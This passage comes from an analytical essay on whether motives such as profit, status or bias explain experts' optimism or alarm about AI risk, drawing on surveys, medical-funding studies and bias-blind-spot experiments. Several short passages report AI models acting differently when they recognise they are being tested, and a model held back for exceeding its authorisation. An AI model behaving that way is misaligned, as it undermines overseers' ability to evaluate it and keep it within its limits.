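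This would be a debunking explanation based on ignorance, and it is plausible for some sceptics. But the causation could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the view that risks are overstated was also weak, at 0.23, which leaves about 95% of the variation unexplained. People can also know the idea without knowing the term. Few knew the term well, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

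A sceptic could use the same survey to argue that pessimists fear AI because they don't know how it works, since the most worried participants were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. If being unfamiliar with one literature discredits the optimists, being slightly less familiar with the other should count a little against the pessimists.

Field also asked when people would like someone to build AGI. Participants who wanted it soon tended to agree that we can always turn AI off, averaging 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, while those who never wanted it disagreed, averaging 1.8. This comes close to the test for wishful thinking that AI Impacts proposed. People may believe what suits their wishes, but the belief could also be causing the wish, since thinking that AI has a reliable off switch is a good reason to want it sooner, and thinking that it lacks one is a good reason to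 want to wait.

To test whether arguments change minds, Field randomly gave each survey participant one of four short texts. Three warned about technology, including one by Stuart Russell on why AI might not do what people intend, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Field takes this as a sign that people hold firm worldviews, and thinks they may be defensive.

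The result doesn't justify much criticism of either side. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. And an expert who has thought about AI for years shouldn't change her mind much after reading an excerpt for five minutes.

Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted took part, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply. The results are therefore a better guide to the respondents' views than to those of AI experts in general.

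### Why traits in the public don't explain experts

Psychologists can also study whether people who are religious, anxious or convinced that the end times are near fear AI more than others do. Such a correlation in the general public would not by itself show that these traits explain why AI researchers are afraid.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of the public expect the end times soon, and that 60% of them fear an AI catastrophe, compared with 40% of everyone else. Then 46% of the public fear a catastrophe. If the belief in the end times causes the whole difference, 40% would still be afraid without it, so the belief accounts for six of the 46 percentage points. Now suppose that 5% of AI researchers expect the end times, and that the same rates of fear apply. Then 41% of researchers fear a catastrophe, and the belief accounts for one point.

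The same rates may not hold for researchers. Most members of the public have never studied an argument about self-improving AI, so their general sense that the world is going well or badly may determine their survey answers. Researchers have more to go on. A patient's anxiety may predict whether he thinks a mole is cancerous, but we wouldn't use that correlation to explain what a dermatologist sees under the microscope. Anxiety may occasionally influence the dermatologist's judgement too, but we would need a study of dermatologists to find out.

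Koçak and colleagues found that, after adjusting for profession and date, the odds of a podcast guest's conclusion being pessimistic instead of neutral were about 44% lower for women than for men. This result covers every topic related to AI, from jobs to privacy, and the study didn't measure concern for status, so it isn't direct evidence that men are more afraid of AI because it threatens the status of clever men. Maes thought men long for immortality in a machine because they don't go through pregnancy and birth, which would make them more hopeful about AI. A difference between the sexes can't by itself tell us which of these motives, if either, influences men's opinions.

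## What money and employment show about optimism and alarm

A person's financial interests are easier to observe than their longing for God or their fear of losing status. Salaries, grants and shareholdings leave records, so researchers can compare the conclusions of people who have a financial stake with those of people who don't, as medical researchers have done for decades.

### Funding and conclusions in medicine

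Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. Review articles summarise existing studies, so their authors could draw on much the same evidence. Two assessors judged the quality of each article without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero expected to find. Barnes and Bero counted an author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they knew the author had taken its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

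Of the 106 reviews, 39 (37%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and affiliated authors wrote 29 of them. After adjustment for quality, peer review, topic and year, the odds of this conclusion were 88.4 times as high for affiliated authors as for others (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5), and even the lower bound is a very large effect. None of the other factors predicted the conclusion, so a reader couldn't have spotted the affiliated reviews by looking for poor quality.

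Effects in drug research are much smaller. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The table gives risk ratios, meaning the rate of each outcome in sponsored studies divided by its rate in the others.

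| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 50 in 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that 67 in 100 sponsored ones did. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

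Sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment). Lundh and colleagues therefore think sponsored studies are biased in ways the standard checks miss. Medical Xpress (2017) lists several ways a sponsor can influence a study, from how the question is framed to "spin" in the conclusions. For example, a company might test its drug against too weak a dose of a rival's.

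A more innocent explanation for some of the favourable results could be that companies mostly pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work. But that doesn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies match their own results less often.

Research on drinks shows a similar pattern. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications about milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times as high when the manufacturer funded the work as when industry gave nothing. Among 35 experimental studies, none of the 16 funded entirely by industry found an unfavourable effect, while seven of the other 19 did. If funding made no difference, the chance of all seven being among those 19 would be less than 1%.

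### Why a discount is not a refutation

Because we now know that passive smoking is harmful, we can estimate how often reviews by authors affiliated with the tobacco industry were wrong. If the adjustments made little difference, an odds ratio of 88 implies that only about two affiliated reviews found harm. There were therefore about 31 affiliated reviews, and 29 of them (94%) were wrong, compared with ten of the other 75 (13%).

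Suppose affiliated authors would always have reported no harm if smoke had been harmless. Their reassurance then had a likelihood ratio of 1/0.94, or about 1.07, so a reader in 1995 should have given it almost no weight. If the same assumption held for other authors, their reassurance had a ratio of 7.5.

A sponsored drug trial deserves a smaller discount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of new drugs work, and that independent trials reach favourable conclusions for 60% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. A favourable independent trial then raises the probability that a drug works from 50% to 75%. If sponsorship turns some unfavourable conclusions into favourable ones, just often enough to produce Cochrane's ratio of 1.34, a favourable sponsored trial still raises the probability to 64%, so a doctor who ignored all sponsored trials would lose useful evidence.

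These figures describe groups of studies, so they can't show that a particular study is wrong. Ten mistaken reviews of passive smoking had authors with no known tobacco ties. If a statistician has the patient records from a sponsored trial, they can check the result directly, and it matters much less who paid for the trial.

The figures also don't show that money changed anyone's mind. Tobacco companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted that smoke was harmful. Those scientists may have been entirely sincere, which matters a lot to how we judge them but little to a reader, because their reviews would have been reassuring either way.

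Estimating the risk from AI is more like writing a review article than running a drug trial. A trial follows a protocol and counts patients, while a forecaster has to weigh many kinds of evidence by judgement, so motives can influence the result more easily. But while the tobacco industry's interest in passive smoking was obvious, critics disagree about whether AI companies benefit from optimism or from alarm.

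### What the surveys of AI researchers measure

No study has measured how pay changes a person's estimate of the risk from AI. The closest evidence comes from surveys that compare people who work in industry with people who don't.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. Researchers in industry and in academia both gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Both groups also gave a median of 5% for the chance that machines able to do every task better than people would have an extremely bad outcome overall. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about an extremely good outcome, with a median of 12.75% compared with 10% in academia.

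This is some evidence against the view that a company salary makes researchers dismiss the danger. An effect as large as the one in the tobacco reviews would be hard to miss. A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed, because many people give round numbers such as 5%, and two groups can share a median even if far more people in one group answer zero.

The comparison is also crude. "Industry" includes people at companies that would lose nothing if governments restricted the most advanced AI, and the survey didn't record whether respondents owned shares. Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who had and hadn't responded, and found that industry researchers were 61% as likely to respond as the average researcher. If those who thought the subject silly ignored the invitation, the true industry median could be lower.

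The survey's own funding deserves the same scrutiny, because the foundation that paid for it, Open Philanthropy, also supports work on AI risk. Even if the foundation wanted high estimates, that wouldn't explain why respondents in industry and academia gave the same estimate.

Other surveys include too few people from the leading companies to show what their employees believe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Of its 272 experts, 102 worked at universities and nine at companies that build the most advanced AI. If five of those nine had called a risk severe, the true share among such employees could be from about 21% to 86%.

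The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues found that guests from industry were less likely than others to reach pessimistic conclusions about AI, even after adjustment for topic. The result covers every kind of risk, including jobs and privacy. Podcast guests are more likely than ordinary researchers to be founders or executives, so they may have larger stakes and more reason to watch what they say. But people who think AI is dangerous may avoid jobs in the industry, which would produce the same difference without money changing anyone's opinion.

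University researchers aren't independent of industry either. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares technology companies' funding of academic work on AI ethics with tobacco companies' funding of health research. It argues that machine learning has a conflict of interest similar to the one health policy would have if 10,000 of its researchers travelled to a conference that tobacco companies paid for. A professor with no industry salary may also need a company's permission to run an experiment. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) points out that research on language technology increasingly needs data and computing power that companies control.

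Readers often can't tell who has a stake. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the seventeen people who wrote a well-known article on AI policy didn't disclose in the article that they had ties to companies. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of several AI firms. Disclosure would have helped readers decide how much to trust the authors' judgement, though it wouldn't have shown whether the article's proposals were good.

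A better study would follow the same people over time. Researchers could ask several hundred AI employees for their estimates every six months and record when each one joined or left a company and received or sold shares. If estimates of danger fell after people received shares and rose again after they sold them, the debunker would have the evidence of causation that is now missing. The same study could follow people who take jobs at safety organisations.

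### Profit as a cause of both beliefs

People often explain optimism about AI risk as a way to protect revenue. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that a powerful industry facing regulation has an interest in denying risks and delaying action. It lists quotations and invites readers to guess which come from recent debates about AI and which from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The exercise shows that asking for more evidence can be a delaying tactic. But people also ask for more evidence when there isn't enough, so the similarity between the quotations can't show which is happening with AI.

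Other critics attribute alarm about AI to the profit motive. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls talk of extinction a "humble brag" aimed at investors. He adds that if Sam Altman says OpenAI's technology could end the world and Dario Amodei doesn't say the same of Anthropic's, OpenAI appears to have the better models. Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* cites a Super Bowl advert in which Amazon's assistant Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways. The advert's makers evidently didn't expect the killings to put customers off, though they may have expected viewers to find the idea absurd.

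A third explanation is regulatory capture, which means getting the government to make rules that serve the companies it regulates. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in 2023 that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Both men had interests of their own: Ng invests in AI start-ups, many of which would benefit from free models, and Sacks is a technology investor.

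Critics use the profit motive to explain both optimism and alarm about AI risk. Like pride, it can't help us choose between them unless critics specify who profits from saying what, and to whom. People can then check the predictions that each explanation makes.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Optimism protects revenue | Companies play down danger most when lawmakers are considering expensive rules |
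| Alarm advertises the product | Executives sound more frightened in public than in private, and present the danger as one their company can handle |
| Alarm brings rules that shut out rivals | Companies support rules that burden small competitors more than themselves |
| Researchers are paid to worry | Estimates of danger rise when people take safety jobs and fall when they leave |

According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon wrote in his resignation post that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press to sound reasonable, and voice their fears in private. This is some evidence against the advertising explanation, which predicts the opposite. But it is one man's account, and outsiders can't check it unless private messages become public, for example in a lawsuit.

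Hubinger's admission that there is no plan yet is also an odd advertisement, because a company that used danger to market itself would want to market the solution too. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger made the admission in a reply that called Coxon correct.

Hamiel regards the companies' failure to rebut Coxon as a sign that they welcome the attention. But companies whose leaders agreed with Coxon wouldn't rebut him either, and a company that thought he was wrong but had itself warned of extinction probably wouldn't, because it would have to contradict its own statements. Their silence therefore hardly helps us tell which of these explanations is right.

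At least one case fits poorly with the charge that AI companies raise alarm so that regulation will keep small rivals out of the market. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a 2025 California law whose strictest duties apply to AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those duties cover Anthropic and its largest competitors but not small ones. A critic could answer that large companies can easily afford to comply and may gain their customers' trust by doing so. That is possible, but it would be a different motive from keeping out small rivals.

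The science writer Adam Becker makes a different point, which Religion News Service quotes from The Atlantic. He says that people who predict that superintelligence will destroy humanity "serve the same interests" as people who believe it will solve all our problems. This is a claim about who benefits from a belief, and those people may have had no part in causing it. A doctor's warning about an epidemic can raise the share price of a company that makes masks, but the company didn't cause the doctor's belief. To turn Becker's point into a debunking argument, someone would have to show that the benefit helps explain why the pessimists hold their view.

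### Not believing it, and believing it because it pays

Critics who use the marketing explanation often move between calling executives dishonest and calling them sincere but biased. According to Religion News Service, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna grant in *The AI Con* that some people who sign statements about AI risk are genuinely concerned, but say others are running a con that uses danger to make the technology look powerful. They name Musk and Altman, who want investment in their companies, and Malo Bourgon of MIRI, who wants funding for his research centre.

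Ball says that technology companies cultivated a myth of brilliant men who make things the rest of us can't understand, so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. Someone might begin by exaggerating to impress investors, then come to believe his own claims after repeating them so often and hiring people who agree.

Sincere bias of this kind is probably more common than lying. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) notes that many effects of conflicts of interest are unconscious, and that people make up justifications afterwards. A researcher with shares in an AI company may honestly decide that a worrying test result was a fluke.

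Detecting lying and detecting bias require different evidence. An executive's private messages would show that he was lying if he laughed at his own warnings in them. If he sounded terrified instead, he wasn't lying, but he could still be terrified because everyone around him earns a living from the idea that AI will change everything. To detect this bias, we have to look at how he handles evidence, for example whether he demands more of studies that find AI limited than of studies that find it powerful.

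Critics sometimes ask why people who fear extinction keep building AI. According to Yeniçağ, Coxon says that many people at OpenAI haven't really taken in the risk, while people at Anthropic understand it but feel they have to get there first because they think nobody else will act responsibly. A financial motive could easily affect the belief that they have to get there first. An employee who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has a strong reason to quit, but if he also thinks a worse company would build it anyway, he can justify staying and keeping his shares. So a debunker may do better to question the belief that building AI is the responsible response to the danger than to question the estimate of the danger itself.

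Coxon voiced this suspicion about his own side. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* quotes him as admitting that people in the industry sometimes exaggerate the fear of falling behind China or a rival and use it as an excuse to go faster.

### Researchers who are paid to worry

People who work on AI safety would lose their jobs if everyone became convinced that AI was harmless. This gives them a motive to find some danger, but not necessarily a large one. A safety institute can justify its budget as well with a 2% chance of extinction as with a 50% chance, since 2% would still be an enormous risk. The motive therefore better explains why nobody at the institute says 0% than why some say 50%. Campaigners and authors differ because a more frightening number can bring them more attention. Hamiel calls this "audience capture", meaning that people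 produce more of whatever their followers reward.

Optimists have a similar excuse for moderate views. A company can sell its product if people think the risk is small, even if they don't think it is zero.

The order of events can help test the charge. Hamiel suggests that Hubinger's high estimate is unsurprising because he worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic. That history does suggest that MIRI's ideas influenced him, but it also makes it unlikely that his fear began with Anthropic's salary, because he was already working on the danger at a nonprofit. The debunker has to blame either the money or the earlier influence, or explain how much each contributed.

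Surveys can't yet show whether working in AI safety makes people more worried or whether worried people choose that work. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, people who had thought a lot about the social impact of AI gave extinction a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Safety researchers presumably think about it more than most. Grace and colleagues caution that people may have thought about the subject more because they were already worried, and the same is possible in Field's survey.

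### People who changed employers or changed their minds

Individual cases can't establish a general effect, but some are quite good tests of whether financial interest explains a person's belief, because the interest changed and we can see whether the belief changed too.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. In September 2026, according to Ball, he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable". His salary at Google gave him a reason to be reassuring, and he began to worry before he left, so his departure didn't cause the worry. Fame is an unlikely motive, since he was already one of the most celebrated people in the field. Pride in his life's work could lead him to enjoy thinking it could end the world, as Ball's theory suggests, but it could just as easily lead him to refuse to believe that the work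 was dangerous.

**Yoshua Bengio.** In 2023 Bengio wrote about why he had been slow to take the danger seriously. He had come across the arguments years earlier but hadn't absorbed them, and he thought it had been painful to accept that work he was proud of might do great harm. This is unusual evidence, because a former optimist is offering a debunking explanation of his own optimism. We shouldn't rely on it too heavily, because people are poor judges of what caused their beliefs, and someone who has changed his mind naturally looks for a flaw in his earlier self. Even if he is right about himself, other optimists may have studied the arguments carefully and rejected them. Bengio now has some interest in alarm because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that raises money to develop safer AI, but he founded it after he changed his mind.

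Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that the danger was overstated. According to Koçak and colleagues, he argued that everyone would have an AI assistant to block manipulation by hostile AI systems, much as a filter blocks spam, and that breakthroughs would spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. The second argument suited Meta, which was giving away its models at the time. He left in late 2025 to found his own AI company and remained a sceptic, which counts against the idea that his Meta salary was responsible for his view. Financial interest could still play a part, because he works in AI and his company would suffer if governments restricted research. His claim about how quickly breakthroughs spread can be checked against the record of who copied what, and when.

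Before Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize in 2025, they worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that received much of its money from a foundation concerned about AI risk. They later wrote the attack on Yudkowsky and Soares. A pessimist might suspect that people who leave such circles and found AI companies stopped worrying because they wanted to build something. If they published their reasons for optimism before they had any plan for a company, their shares in it can't explain the change. If they published them only afterwards, the suspicion is stronger. But they could still have changed their minds first and started the company partly as a result, since people who come to think AI is safe have one less reason not to start one.

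People can found an AI company without being optimistic about AI. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he co-founded OpenAI the same year. In 2023 Musk signed a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and founded xAI. These founders did not have to persuade themselves that AI was safe before they could profit from it, though critics can call this hypocrisy.

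### What Jacob Coxon gave up

Critics and supporters discuss Coxon's resignation more than any other case. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave up his Anthropic equity to leave. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and that Coxon left after four. He could have waited two more months, owned some of his shares, and then given the same warning. Other researchers who quit AI companies over safety usually left after years in the job, when they already owned their shares.

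This makes it hard to believe that he was lying to promote Anthropic. He no longer gains if its value rises, and he accused the company of gambling with people's lives. He still owns shares in OpenAI, however. If Hamiel is right that fear of extinction attracts investors, the warning could make those shares more valuable. But the pause in AI development that Coxon thinks may be necessary would probably lower their value.

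The sacrifice is weaker evidence against the charge that people are paid to worry. A man whose post reaches over a hundred million people can expect invitations and job offers, and perhaps a book contract. He couldn't have been sure of that when he resigned, because most resignation posts attract little notice, and he couldn't have known what his shares would be worth. So we know he accepted a probable loss, but not how large it was.

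It also doesn't show whether an ideology persuaded him, since people give up money for false beliefs as well as true ones. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He was therefore already worried before his four months there, and those months may have confirmed that fear.

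What he saw at work matters more for the first-order question than what he gave up. The Free Press Journal reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he was concerned that competition would force companies to cut corners. He also said that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them and take this into account in their answers. Other people can check that claim by experiment, without relying on his word.

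The beliefs of employees who stay are harder to infer than those of employees who leave. Employees are paid to stay, so the thousands who haven't resigned may be confident that AI is safe, or frightened but unwilling to lose their shares. Counting every remaining employee as an optimist is the same mistake as treating a few dramatic resignations as typical of the whole industry.

### When a company gives up revenue

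Companies sometimes hold back products, citing safety concerns. This is better evidence of what they believe than a speech, if they lose something by doing it. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because of possible misuse, then released it nine months later. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so it lost little by waiting and got a lot of press coverage. The case fits fairly well with the view that companies voice safety concerns as marketing.

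It fits a more recent case much less well. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. By then OpenAI had large revenues and strong competitors, so holding back a finished model was expensive.

But a company that dismissed the risk of extinction might have done the same. An AI agent that exceeds its authority could break into a customer's systems or delete the customer's files. The customer would sue, and after the break-in at Hugging Face in July, another incident would have badly damaged OpenAI's reputation.

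Suppose, for illustration, that a company that fears extinction would shelve such a model 90% of the time, one that fears only lawsuits and bad publicity would do so 75% of the time, and one that sees danger purely as a selling point would do so 10% of the time. The decision is then nine times as likely from the first company as from the third, which counts heavily against the marketing explanation. It is only 1.2 times as likely from the first as from the second, so someone who had thought those two motives equally probable should raise the probability of the fear of extinction from 50% to about 55%.

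To distinguish the two, we would need to see a company make a decision that lawyers and publicists wouldn't recommend, such as stopping a profitable line of research that had caused no incidents or giving its best safety methods to competitors. Even then, people in the company may have different motives. Researchers may want to stop a project because they fear extinction, lawyers because they fear a lawsuit, and directors because both groups have advised them to.

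Optimistic companies can also back their words with money. An executive who publicly says that the chance of catastrophe is negligible could agree to pay in full for any large-scale harm his systems cause, and buy insurance to cover it. If he is right, the promise should cost very little. If his lobbyists instead ask lawmakers to cap the company's liability, he may still be right about AI, but his company isn't acting as though it were sure.

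## Experiments on how people explain their opponents' beliefs

A critic who attributes an optimist's views on AI to the shares he owns, or a pessimist's to her donors, is judging why another person holds a belief. Psychologists have studied such judgements and found that people see bias much more readily in others, especially opponents, than in themselves.

### The bias blind spot

In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 24 Stanford students short descriptions of eight common biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. The descriptions did not include the word "bias". The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each tendency, on a scale from 1 to 9. Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

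Stanford students might have some grounds for thinking they reason better than the average American, so Pronin and colleagues asked 30 others to compare themselves with their own classmates. The gap in rated bias shrank but remained, at 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco's airport had a similar result. Any one student may really be less biased than her classmates, but the students in a class can't, on average, be less biased than their classmates.

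Telling people about a bias did little to make them admit it. Of 91 students who compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as objectivity and selfishness, 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that most people do this, and said how they thought an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 admitted that they had rated themselves too highly. If about half of the 91 were better than average, at least 14 students were wrong about themselves and denied it.

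In the last experiment, 20 pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence. The experimenter gave a good score to one randomly chosen member of each pair and a bad score to the other. In 15 pairs the students showed the expected bias, with the higher scorer considering the test more valid. The students in these pairs then rated how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test, averaging 4.30 out of 7 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves. Nearly all of this difference came from students with good scores, who suspected their partners of making excuses. A successful AI founder who attributes her critics' worries to envy may be making the same mistake.

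These samples were small. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated the main survey in a preregistered study of 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. The blind spot appeared again, with a gap of about one standard deviation, slightly larger than in the original. The paper also repeated the study of self-ratings, and only 18% of 621 Americans admitted they might have flattered themselves. It didn't repeat the experiment with pairs.

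Pronin and colleagues found no such gap for faults that people easily notice in themselves, such as procrastination, and concluded that the blind spot arises partly because people can't observe their own biases at work. But in the larger samples, people thought themselves better than others on these faults too, though by a smaller margin. The original explanation may still be partly right, but a general wish to look good probably plays a larger role than the first study suggested. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as "mixed".

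*Everyone I don't like is biased* (2026) reports that people considered themselves much less biased than an acquaintance they disliked, but no less biased than one they liked. Democrats and Republicans thought themselves somewhat less biased than members of their own party and much less biased than their opponents. A reader who dislikes Andreessen or Yudkowsky therefore has reason to be especially careful about accepting an explanation that attributes his beliefs to bias.

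### When a personal stake looks like insight

Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005), in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, propose that people look for bias in themselves and in others in different ways. To check themselves, they look inward for signs of wishful thinking, but find little because most biases leave no such signs. To check someone else, they apply a general theory, such as that people believe what suits them. In one study, 127 Cornell students judged whether their own or another student's self-ratings of character were biased, then described how they had decided. Those judging themselves reported looking inward more, and those judging another student reported using general theories more.

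In a related experiment, students judged whether wishful thinking had influenced predictions about a person's future. The further another student's predictions were from what people expected, the more they suspected him of bias (a correlation of 0.45). Their ratings of their own bias did not depend on how unusual their own predictions were. If people judge AI forecasts the same way, most of them will think a forecaster with an unusually high or low estimate is biased.

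The students were also more willing to admit bias in their judgements in general than in the specific judgements they had just made. An AI researcher may therefore sincerely agree that everyone in the field has conflicts of interest, and still think the estimate she is defending is unaffected by them.

Ehrlinger and colleagues then asked how people think a personal stake in a dispute affects someone's view of it. In late 2000, after violence broke out between Israelis and Palestinians, they approached 68 people at campus events about the conflict. Jewish, Arab and Muslim participants said whether their own background was more likely to give a person insight or bias, and answered the same question about the other side's background. Each side thought the other's background was more biasing than its own. Arab and Muslim participants thought their own background gave them insight on balance,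 while Jewish participants thought theirs made little difference either way.

The result was the same when the stakes were lower, and when people judged a member of their own group instead of themselves. In one version, 79 Cornell students imagined a student panel on whether the university should stop considering ethnicity in admissions. In another, 75 athletes imagined a panel on whether varsity athletes, who represent the university, should have to share their weight room with intramural athletes, who compete within it. Participants marked a 16-centimetre line to show whether a panel member's background would help or hinder him in seeing the issue clearly. Positive figures in the table mean it would help.

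| Who answered | Panel member from their own group | Panel member from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| White students | 0.53 | −1.89 |
| Ethnic minority students | 2.86 | −2.40 |
| Varsity athletes | 2.41 | −4.22 |
| Intramural athletes | 0.90 | −2.14 |

Varsity and intramural athletes can't both be right about whose status distorts judgement. But as Ehrlinger and colleagues acknowledge, a stake can bring knowledge as well as a motive, and the experiment didn't measure how much of each any group had. For example, an engineer at an AI company has watched its systems fail and recover, but also owns shares in the company. A safety researcher has spent years looking for ways those systems could go wrong, and is paid to find some. If they disagree, each is likely to emphasise what they have learned from their own job and what the other earns from theirs.

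### Accusations against scientists

The experiments so far concern people who make accusations of bias, but Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) studied the people who hear them, in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*. They gave 439 American students, and then 199 adults from across the United States, a series of claims by named scientists. The claims were invented or obscure, so that participants would not already have firm opinions about them. In one, a Dr Martinez says that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers.

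Participants saw some claims alone and others with one of six attacks. They rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose), and were told to judge whether it was true and disregard their opinion of the scientist. The table shows how much each attack changed the average rating, with negative numbers meaning less belief.

| Attack | Example | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the study | It had no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
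| Fraud in the same study | He fabricated some of its data | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| Fraud in earlier work | He fabricated data in an earlier paper | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| Conflict of interest | The powder's maker has paid him as a consultant for over eight years | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| Poor education | His university had very low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Sloppiness | Many researchers in his field consider him sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

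The first four attacks all reduced belief, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. The last two had no clear effect. An alleged conflict of interest reduced belief about as much as a flaw in the study or an allegation of fraud did, although Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the evidence to have a larger effect than a purely personal attack.

Participants weren't necessarily wrong to consider the consultancy. Dr Martinez's word was their only evidence for the claim, and his consultancy was a reason to trust it less. Few people would believe that foot powder prevents cancer before hearing it from a scientist, and an undercutting defeater should return them to that earlier doubt.

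But their reactions were badly out of proportion. Fabricated data leave a study with almost no value as evidence, while medical research suggests that industry funding should usually reduce confidence in a study much less. If they had weighed each attack by how much it weakened the evidence, they would have reacted far more strongly to fraud than to a consulting fee in the same study. They would also have reacted to the charge of sloppiness, since careless scientists make more mistakes. A debunking argument can therefore persuade people much more than it should, and a critic will be more persuasive accusing an opponent of greed than of incompetence, regardless of which charge is true.

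Accusations of bias can also turn people against true claims. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites say conflicts of interest are rife in medical research, and suggest that this tactic may have contributed to the movement's success. Some of those conflicts are real, but vaccines still prevent disease. If a newspaper reports that AI companies profit from talk of extinction, many readers may lose as much confidence in the warnings as if someone had found a serious flaw in the safety tests. Readers could also lose confidence in an expert's reassurances after learning that he owns shares in those companies. Neither reaction would show how good the argument was.

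The participants in these experiments were students, travellers and members of the public, not AI risk experts, and most were judging matters they knew little about. Experts may react differently to an accusation. Barnes and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study of scientists, who cared much more about a researcher's methods than about who paid for the work. But expertise doesn't seem to remove the blind spot. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite evidence that doctors think gifts from drug companies strongly affect their colleagues' judgement but not their own.

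### What entitles us to call an opponent biased

When two people who know the same evidence disagree, each has some reason to become less confident. Either can stay confident by deciding that the other is biased. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) asks how dismissing people's views in this way might work, and how often it can make keeping a belief rational despite disagreement.

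Discounting an opponent's belief as biased seems to require a comparison. Suppose Clara, the founder, wants to discount the belief of Joel, the former church member who expects AI to kill everyone. She needs a reason to think that she is less biased than he is, so showing that his upbringing biases him isn't enough. If her shares bias her just as much in the other direction, she has no more right to keep her view than he has to keep his.

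The reason that comes most easily to Clara is that she has looked for bias in her own thinking and found none. The experiments show that this is weak evidence, because biased people usually find none either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of unbiased people and 80% of biased people find no bias when they look inward. If Clara starts out thinking she is equally likely to be biased or unbiased, finding no bias should lower the probability that she is biased only from 50% to about 46%.

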